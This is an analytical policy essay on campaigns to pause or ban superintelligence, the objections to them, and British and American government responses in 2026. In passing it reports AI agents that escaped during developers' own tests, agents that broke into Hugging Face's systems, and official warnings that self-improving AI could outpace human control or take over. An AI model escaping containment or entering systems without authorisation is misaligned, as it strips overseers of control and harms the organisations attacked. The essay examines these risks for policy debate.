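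Companies sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations after the July incidents, and in September several chief executives called for a slower pace. But a short pause to repair a security fault does a company little harm compared with giving up its lead. METR found that Anthropic, one of the companies most willing to talk about slowing down, was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The assessment period included the weeks before and after Amodei's appeal, but most of the acceleration came before he spoke, so the finding doesn't show that he was insincere.

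Critics could answer that companies might reach a binding agreement among themselves, without a statute. But the companies would still need someone to check compliance, and a newcomer that hadn't signed could overtake them all. The objection therefore shows at most that the industry could write the limit itself, and a law would still be needed to enforce it.

### China and secret projects

Vinge's old objection, that a country which forbids a technology only hands it to someone else, still has the most influence on governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

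Petitioners concede the point and ask for a treaty. Miotti of ControlAI wants bilateral agreements first, backed by deterrence and by Western control over the chips that frontier training requires. He doesn't want a global regulator. But control over chips gives the West leverage only while China depends on foreign ones, and export controls give China a strong reason to make its own.

China has its own reason to agree. If nobody can control a superintelligence, neither Beijing nor Washington gains anything by building one first, but if somebody can, the winner could gain a decisive advantage. A government's willingness to sign therefore depends on whether it believes that a superintelligence can't be controlled. If both governments are unsure, each may keep trying to build one in case it can be.

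The objection defeats the case for a long American ban that ignores what other countries do, but not for a short pause, which might use up the six-month lead without letting a rival get ahead, or for a ban that takes effect when a rival accepts the same terms. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a ban in Britain alone would probably move the work abroad, so it would be more useful as a first step toward a treaty than as protection.

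A related worry is that a government could sign the treaty and secretly carry on in a hidden data centre, overtaking the signatories that complied. A hidden project would have fewer chips, find it harder to recruit, and risk discovery through its electricity use or a whistleblower. Companies already do much of their most advanced work in secret, even without a ban. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, trained between July and October 2026, only because the company invited it in. Treaty inspectors would make that kind of secrecy harder.

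### The jump after a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that chips and ideas would keep accumulating during a pause, and that developers would use them all at once when it ended. She also argued that researchers would lose the chance to learn about safety from each new generation of models during the pause.

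Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If both trends continued through a two-year pause on large training runs, the first run afterwards could use about 180 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. That would be a jump of about 34 points on the index, twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A six-month pause would lead to a jump of about eight points.

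This is close to a worst case, because companies that can't train new models would probably buy fewer chips. Even in the worst case, AI would be no more capable after two years than it would have been without the pause. The harm comes from skipping the models in between, which would have given people warning and something to study. A legislature can avoid this by ending the pause gradually. Chan and colleagues propose a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which would work well here because a developer would have to gain the 34 points in stages. Belrose's objection is strong against a pause with a fixed end date and no plan for what follows, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

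### Who would gain power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. They say such policies concentrate power and make society more fragile, because a few approved companies would supply everybody and a single failure could spread widely. They prefer to strengthen defences against misuse and accidents wherever these occur.

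Chan and colleagues think power would become more concentrated without a legal limit than with one. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one, and a company or president with that lead could ignore courts and legislatures. Scher and colleagues think their proposed treaty would carry less risk of authoritarian abuse than the present course.

Whether a legal limit would concentrate power depends on the kind of law. A licensing system favours companies that can afford lawyers and already know the officials, so the Princeton objection applies fully to it. A ban on superintelligence for everyone creates no privileged developer, although officials would need intrusive powers to enforce it. The worst option would be to ban private development but exempt the military, because the government would then have the technology to itself and could legally stop anyone else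 from catching up. Petitioners who worry about concentrated power should insist that any limit also apply to the state.

### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Inspectors could probably find today's large training runs by tracking chips, as the MIRI treaty proposes, but this would gradually become harder as better algorithms reduced the computation needed. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a result that needs 10^24 operations now will need 10^22 in a little over four years. Those are the treaty's two thresholds, so a result that would take a banned run today could by then be achieved with a run small enough to need no approval.

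The treaty's restrictions on research might slow this down, and small runs may gain less than the calculation assumes if algorithms improve mainly at large scale. Even so, the verification objection shows that a fixed compute limit could not hold indefinitely. A limit would still work for several years, but officials would have to lower it repeatedly and back it up with other checks.

Scher and colleagues warn that delaying an agreement will make the problem worse, because chips will spread and supply chains will loosen. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop verification tools before they need them. Several of their other proposals, such as auditors inside the companies and mandatory reports on automated research, would be useful even without a treaty. People who oppose a ban because nobody could verify it have little reason to oppose this work.

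### Present harms and industry hype

Some of the first critics of the 2023 pause letter objected more to the risks it focused on than to the pause it proposed. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models that the letter cited in its first footnote. Days after the letter appeared, they replied that it ignored harms companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They argued that talk of all-powerful machines diverted attention from the people who build and sell them. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-made content, but wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for what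 their products do.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). The letter raised the dangers of floods of propaganda, machines taking all the jobs, and the loss of civilisation. For each, they offered a danger they considered more real: people relying on inaccurate tools, companies using AI to gain power over workers such as artists, and security holes in assistants connected to people's email and other software. They thought exaggerating AI's power helped the companies that sell it, and they preferred regulating products to trying to contain the technology.

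The objection contains two claims that need separate tests. The claim about distraction is partly empirical, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislators, who have time to pass only so many bills.

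The claim about hype is harder to dismiss, because a company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the company's June 2026 essay on self-improvement something of a bait and switch, because it discussed losing control but showed only faster coding under human direction. Marcus had signed the pause letter, so one can support a limit and still distrust the companies' warnings. METR has since found that more than coding had accelerated, though humans still directed the work.

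But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, and hype explains support for vague statements much better than support for bans. The companies endorsed a letter that asked for tools to slow down. They would be unlikely to promote themselves by backing a law that could dissolve them. The criticism is a reason to give less weight to company statements and more to outside evidence, but it doesn't refute the case for a legal limit.

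The critics mostly held to their views in later writing. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat predictions of doom and of paradise as two versions of the same hype. Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument in 2025 and still rejected drastic restrictions. Mitchell moved closest to the petitioners. With three colleagues at Hugging Face, she argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as a system gets more autonomy. Her case for a prohibition rests on safety, privacy and security, and does not depend on an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face in 2026.

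The Hugging Face incident also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones. An autonomous system's break-in to a company's computers is both the kind of security failure that worried Narayanan and Kapoor and the kind of loss of control that the pause letter warned about. Rules for testing and containing such agents would address both concerns.

### The complaint that a pause is too weak

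Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* the same month, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Miotti makes a milder version of this complaint, arguing that slowing AI development helps little if the outcome is still fatal.

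Smith uses the same point to argue against the whole programme. Halving the rate of progress might delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. A complete halt would prevent it, but he doesn't believe governments could achieve one. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as an explosion starts, so slowing down would only add a few pleasant years beforehand.

His examples show that the disagreement is about how long researchers need to learn how to build a safe superintelligence. If they need eight more years, an explosion in 2032 would come too early but one in 2037 would not, so pacing that delayed it from the first date to the second would give them enough time. If they need thirty years, both dates are too early, and only a prohibition lasting that long would help. Nobody can give a reliable figure. Smith in effect assumes that the work can't be finished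 in time, while supporters of pacing assume that it can. The conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence at least doesn't require anyone to guess how long the work will take.

The METR report made some researchers more impatient. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, warned in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. thezvi reports this in *Quickly, There's No Time* and thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but says he has seen no plan likely to make a superintelligence built that year go well.

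Most of the legal remedies would come too late on Christiano's timetable, because ratifying a treaty, locating the world's chips and staffing a new department each take longer than a year. A government that believed him would have to start with what it could order immediately, such as a halt to the largest training runs and to automated research at the few companies able to do it, and negotiate the rest during the halt. The halt would closely resemble the six-month pause in the petition that Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought it too weak.

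## How the British government and Parliament responded

The British government has not ordered a halt to AI training or research. In January 2026 it declined to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence, and in September it refused to support Sobel's bill. By 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had accepted much of the petitioners' argument, but not their main demand. He told MPs that day that AI was getting close to improving itself without human involvement, and said he wanted an international agreement within a year.

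### The Lords debate of 29 January

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces the debate from Hansard, the official record. Ten peers spoke before the minister replied. Five supported a moratorium or something close to it, and the other five thought it unworkable or unwise. Each side included a Labour peer, so the disagreement didn't follow party lines.

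Hunt's most useful precedent was the committee on fertility treatment that Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s. It proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos when, by Hunt's account, researchers could keep an embryo alive for only two days. He argued that settling the question early reassured the public and gave British research an advantage. The example shows that a country can set a limit before the technology reaches it. But the embryo limit was easier to apply than one on superintelligence would be, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. Britain could also adopt the embryo rule alone, because experiments abroad posed no danger to people at home.

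Two peers cited the petitions, but neither did so quite accurately. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that more than 100,000 members of the public had signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Six months later, the statement's site showed a total well below that. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, attributed the statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which he had signed. Lord Strasburger, another Liberal Democrat, described an intelligence explosion in some detail and called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope".

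Some peers who thought a moratorium unworkable still wanted new legal duties. The Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, and wanted researchers to be legally required to tell the government what they were doing. Lord Tarassenko considered a moratorium unenforceable. He suggested that ministers consult on compelling companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI with the developers' agreement.

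Lord Markham, also a Conservative, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build a superintelligence while the West held back, and said such a project would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. For now, though, a terrorist group would struggle to get enough chips. Markham was also objecting to a "one-sided moratorium", whereas Hunt had asked for an international one.

In her reply, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the junior technology minister, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, because they understand the risks in their own sectors. She didn't mention a moratorium and wouldn't speculate about legislation. She said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, so the government would rely on evidence from AISI, which had tested more than 30 models. She also argued that Britain would be safest if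 it was competitive in AI. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) describes this argument as the government's way of dismissing Hunt's request.

Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a medical chatbot, but it comes too late for a system that escapes before anybody sells it. Clement-Jones made nearly this objection in the debate. The July incidents later strengthened his case, since they happened during developers' own tests. Lloyd's reliance on voluntary testing also looks weaker now, because Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before releasing it.

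Her point about competitiveness is reasonable, because a country with no AI industry has little influence over the industry. But it is an argument for investing in AI and has little bearing on whether to seek a treaty, since a government could do both.

### Sobel's bill and its second reading

The governing Labour Party had promised binding AI rules before Sobel proposed a ban. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel quoted its manifesto pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". He complained that, more than a year after the election, ministers still hadn't introduced a bill. He had also just signed an open letter calling for an international prohibition of superintelligence, and he later sponsored a law himself. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports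 that when more than 100 parliamentarians called for stricter rules that December, the technology department said AI was already regulated.

Sobel first backed a smaller measure, a change to the law that would have prepared Britain to switch off AI systems in an emergency, as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* records. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch. Mondaq's legal commentators thought a kill switch could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it.

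On 8 September Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The government said the same day that it would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham three days later, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. There were fewer signatories than supporters listed by ControlAI in Parliament, some of whom may have missed the email or disliked this particular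 bill. The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

Others in Parliament wanted regulation without a ban. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He said he did not want a ban on innovation or scientific work. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world.

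On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, called for an AI bill to deal with threats to human rights. Its reasons were much broader than the fear of an intelligence explosion, so ministers could have met its request with a law that didn't address superintelligence. Mondaq doesn't expect the next King's Speech, in which the government sets out its planned laws, until late 2027 at the earliest. The government can introduce an AI bill sooner if it considers the matter urgent, but it hadn't done so by the end of November.

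Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. That debate apparently didn't take place, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems.

Most private members' bills fail in this way, without MPs voting them down. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and the House normally reserves only 13 Fridays in a session for these bills. On those days, bills from MPs who do well in a ballot get priority over Ten Minute Rule bills. If the House hasn't reached a bill by 2.30 pm, a single MP can block it that day by shouting "object". If MPs are still debating a bill at that time, it loses its place unless at least 100 of them vote to end the debate. The government can give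 extra time to a bill it wants, but ministers had already refused to support Sobel's.

An earlier AI bill shows how little progress even a popular private member's bill may make. The bill, proposed by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond, was much milder. Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024) records its final stage in the Lords on 10 May 2024, when Labour's spokesman saw consensus on the need for some regulation. A general election ended that attempt within weeks. Holmes introduced the bill again in March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no stage after the first reading, which is a formality.

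The debate on 19 November couldn't change the law either, because it was a backbench debate without a bill. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured it to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". That phrase describes the feared feedback loop more closely than the definition in Sobel's bill, which concerns damage to national security. Lake also wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency, as the September letter had asked.

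### Burnham's warning about self-improving AI

Burnham made his statement to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* called this process recursive self-improvement.

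His main evidence was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They believe AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

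AISI had measured how long a cyber task AI could complete by itself. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at under five months. That change raises the growth over a year from about 2.8 times to more than five times. The strongest models since February had improved faster still. This is good evidence that AI's hacking skills are improving more quickly, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to AI improving AI.

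Burnham proposed four guardrails for an international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, and AISI will publish draft technical standards before then. But he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than fivefold between his statement and the summit. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

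### The statement compared with the campaigners' demands

The table compares the November announcements with Sobel's bill, the September letter, two of the main petitions, and an earlier policy brief in which ControlAI proposed licensing and a statutory regulator.

| Demand | Who made it | Burnham's answer in November |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence | Sobel's bill | No ban, but humans "must always retain control" |
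| Monitor and restrict precursors | Sobel's bill | Independent checks on developers, no restrictions on inputs |
| Punish violations as crimes | Sobel's bill | No new offences for AI developers |
| License frontier developers under a statutory regulator | ControlAI's brief | Evaluations by AISI, with no new legal powers |
| Prohibit autonomous self-improvement | ControlAI's brief | A warning about it, but no prohibition |
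| Use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement | September letter | Yes, on guardrails instead of a ban |
| Reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | An agreement in November 2027 |
| Wait for scientific consensus and public buy-in | Statement on Superintelligence | No equivalent condition |

Burnham accepted the request for international leadership almost in full but rejected or ignored the demands that would legally constrain AI companies. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. Stuart Harvey, a software executive quoted in ITPro, argued that Britain should instead make transparency a condition of operating there.

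Burnham hasn't said whether the guardrail on human control would be a law that applies before training or only a principle that companies promise to respect. If it were such a law, companies probably couldn't meet it today, and it would work much like a conditional prohibition. If it is only a principle, they can keep building more capable systems while they look for a way to control them.

On domestic law, the statement falls short of Labour's 2024 manifesto. The only bill Burnham promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, requires essential services and data centres to protect themselves and report serious attacks within 24 hours. It may limit the damage from AI-assisted hacking, but it doesn't regulate the development of frontier models.

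### Whether the campaign changed the government's mind

The campaign clearly influenced Parliament. Hunt and Foster both began their speeches by thanking ControlAI for its support, which backs up its claim to have helped bring about the January debate. ControlAI also drafted Sobel's bill. But the government had heard these arguments repeatedly and still said no in September. If they had been enough to persuade it, it would probably have shifted its position somewhat before late November.

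Events in the days before the statement better explain its timing. A cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. AISI's letter is dated the next day, and he addressed the committee on the Monday.

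The wording also suggests the letter's influence. AISI told Burnham that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and his warning centred on this. The Downing Street release does not mention superintelligence, extinction or a ban, the terms ControlAI uses most.

Officials had already expressed concern. In 2025 Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. That December, a junior minister told Parliament that loss of control "warrants close attention", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The next month, Lord Fairfax of Cameron based another Lords debate on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers had thus received warnings from their own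 officials for at least a year, but by November AISI thought the danger was much closer.

The company leaders may also have influenced the policy. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* summarises principles for legislation that Amodei published in November, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Burnham's guardrails are closer to these principles than to Sobel's bill, although they don't cover pace. He may not have taken them from Amodei, because AISI already specialises in independent evaluation and would probably have recommended it anyway.

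The incidents alone don't explain the change either. Everyone involved already knew about the July break-ins when the government refused to support Sobel's bill. The attack on the pensions ministry affected the government much more directly, but even if the attackers used AI, people misusing a tool is a different problem from AI escaping control. The attack explains Burnham's urgency about cyber defences better than his warning about systems that build themselves.

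The G20 plan is the part of the statement that the campaign has the best claim to have influenced. The lawmakers had requested it in writing eleven weeks earlier. Burnham needed priorities for the presidency anyway, and AI would have been an obvious choice after such a year, but the letter showed him that politicians from several parties would support it. He told MPs that the growth in AI's importance as an issue since he took office in July had been "unbelievable", but didn't say how much of it he attributed to campaigners.

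## How the United States and other governments responded

By early December 2026, no national government had banned superintelligence or ordered a pause in AI training. Officials who took up the subject refused outright, chose milder measures, or wrote the demand into a bill that hasn't passed.

| Response | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Milder measure, since revoked |
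| European Union rules on general-purpose models | Apply from August 2025 | Milder measure |
| United Nations scientific panel on AI | Created August 2025 | Milder measure |
| American data centre moratorium bill, S. 4214 | March 2026 | Draft that quotes two petitions but adopts a different measure |
| Trump's speech to the United Nations | September 2026 | Refusal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Adoption in draft |
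| US–China dialogue on AI | September 2026 | Milder measure |
| White House accord with AI companies | September 2026 | Milder measure |

### Biden and the pause letter

In early April 2023, days after the pause letter came out, President Joe Biden told his science advisers that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, but he never asked a laboratory to stop training AI systems. When reporters asked him whether AI was dangerous, he said that remained to be seen. That July, seven companies voluntarily promised the White House, among other things, to have outsiders test their systems before release.

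The first binding rule was Biden's Executive Order 14110, in October. It required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. That threshold is about five times the computation that outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, so the order probably covered no model that existed when Biden signed it. The order required only reporting, whereas the letter had asked for a halt to training just above GPT-4's level.

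Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained steps towards two secondary requests in the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which had asked governments to track large pools of computing power and promote the marking of AI-made content. But many other people had proposed the same measures. The steps in the order did not last long as federal policy, because Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

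### Two petitions quoted in a Senate bill

The clearest trace of the petitions in American legislation is in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 4214 on 25 March. It opens with findings, which set out why Congress should act. These first list ten executives and scientists and what they have predicted or are building. Six of the ten entries are about machines replacing workers, and only Hinton's gives odds of extinction. The findings then list six calls for regulation or a pause, the last two of which are the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence.

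Sanders quotes the pause letter's questions about propaganda, jobs and losing control of civilisation, then its demand for a six-month pause. He credits the letter to "more than 1,000" leaders and researchers, though over 30,000 people had signed by then. He uses an ellipsis to leave out the sentence saying that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that the risks are manageable. The omission is odd because his own bill works in much the same way, keeping a moratorium until certain conditions are met.

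He quotes the 2025 demand with both of its conditions, but attributes it to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders". He does not mention Steve Bannon or the evangelical signatories, who might have interested a Republican senator most.

The binding provisions of S. 4214, unlike its findings, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills, harming the climate, taking subsidies or going ahead without local consent. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The conditions don't include scientific consensus on superintelligence or public buy-in. The closest is a requirement that approved products not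 threaten "the future of humanity", which is listed alongside privacy and the well-being of working families.

The moratorium would be a partial brake on an intelligence explosion, because companies could keep training models and automating their research in existing data centres. At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues report, more computation and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by 12 to 15 each year. Even if a construction freeze completely stopped the growth in computation, better algorithms could still triple effective computing power each year. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training.

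The moratorium covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense racks or liquid cooling AI chips need. A site just under 20 megawatts could power about 14,000 H100s, which could exceed 10^25 operations in two or three weeks. Whether the moratorium covered such a site would depend on how a court interpreted "at scale".

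To answer the objection that other countries would carry on, Sanders also included a ban on American firms exporting computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. No country has anything close to all of these laws, so the ban would at first cut off nearly all foreign buyers, including allies.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to place a moratorium on AI data centers. It aimed to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the "existential harm" AI poses to society. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had opposed the bill before the announcement. It warned of limited internet capacity and slower critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie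 Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

### The superintelligence ban in Congress

Six months later Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Casar leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, was one of the original House sponsors. The Standard reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Senate committee also has S. 4214.

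Some employees of the leading laboratories publicly supported the ban. The Los Angeles Times names two, far fewer than the thousand or more people who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and he objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Supporting the bill is a much bigger commitment than signing the letter, because the bill would halt much of what their employers do and could dissolve a company that broke the law.

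Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fear of superintelligence but did not endorse their ban. He said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the issue seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, also wanted an agreement with China, on "basic inspections and safety standards". Both statements appear in Roll Call, along with Casar's reply to companies that would prefer voluntary commitments. He said no other industry gets to operate by its own tolerance for risk.

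Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that leaders could do the same now. The treaty is evidence that rivals can agree to restrain themselves. It is a weaker precedent for verifying limits on AI, because Reagan and Gorbachev were bargaining over missiles that inspectors could count.

A member of the public raised a different objection. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that after Ansari called for the ban again in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because medical research using AI might save his life. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. That is a fair answer for narrow medical tools, many of which use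 far less computation than the threshold. But if the breakthroughs turn out to need new frontier models, the pause would delay them, possibly beyond this patient's lifetime. Supporters of the bill have to argue that the risk to everyone justifies such a delay.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, 2026; NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). The next day, Ansari said that a pause and a ban should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December. This had no legal effect, because only a president can declare an emergency, and no vote followed. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders's bill had not moved in the Senate since September. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he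 plans to reintroduce it in January.

He will have more allies then, including Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that El-Sayed has backed similar proposals. NPR lists seven Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans, which would bring them from 47 to 54, counting the independents who sit with them. Most bills, however, need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Trump has also promised to veto Democratic legislation, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all of them vote. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, and there is no sign that they all do, the sponsors would need six Republicans to get it through the Senate and 13 to override a veto there.

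Sanders is set to chair the committee that handles health, education and labour, where he can call company heads to testify about AI and jobs, but the ban went to the Commerce Committee. Ansari sits on two subcommittees of House Oversight, the committee that received the House bill, but has no leadership post. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair House Oversight, responded to the election result by telling the administration to "lawyer up". The committee may spend its time investigating Trump and his family's businesses.

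The election is also hard to read as a mandate for a ban. AP and NPR describe voters angry about high prices and corruption, and AP adds the war with Iran. Sanders called the local votes against data centres "an unmistakable message" in a speech quoted by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Giella counts 46 wins for restrictions out of 47 measures, while Landes counts roughly 33 out of 45. These votes were mostly about electricity bills and noise.

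A milder bill, S. 2938, would create a federal testing programme and already has support from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chaired a Commerce subcommittee, joined them in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. Trump said that after the vetoes "at some point we'll probably make deals". The testing programme could be attached to a spending bill that he and Congress have to agree on anyway, but a permanent ban seems much too large for that sort of bargain.

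### The Trump administration

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as Global News reports. In the same speech, he described superintelligence as a race that America was leading and said that whoever wins it "wins". He did not engage with the petitioners' argument that nobody wins such a race if nobody can control the result.

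Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, though it includes some measures against national security risks. This is nearly the opposite of what the ban bill would require. An executive order can't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and a later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. But while Trump is in office, it shows which bills he is likely to veto.

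Vice President JD Vance has been less certain than this policy suggests. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. That May, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. This was Vinge's objection, but Vance raised it as a doubt about whether a pause would work, and a verified agreement with China could in principle remove that doubt. He made both remarks well before the incidents of July 2026.

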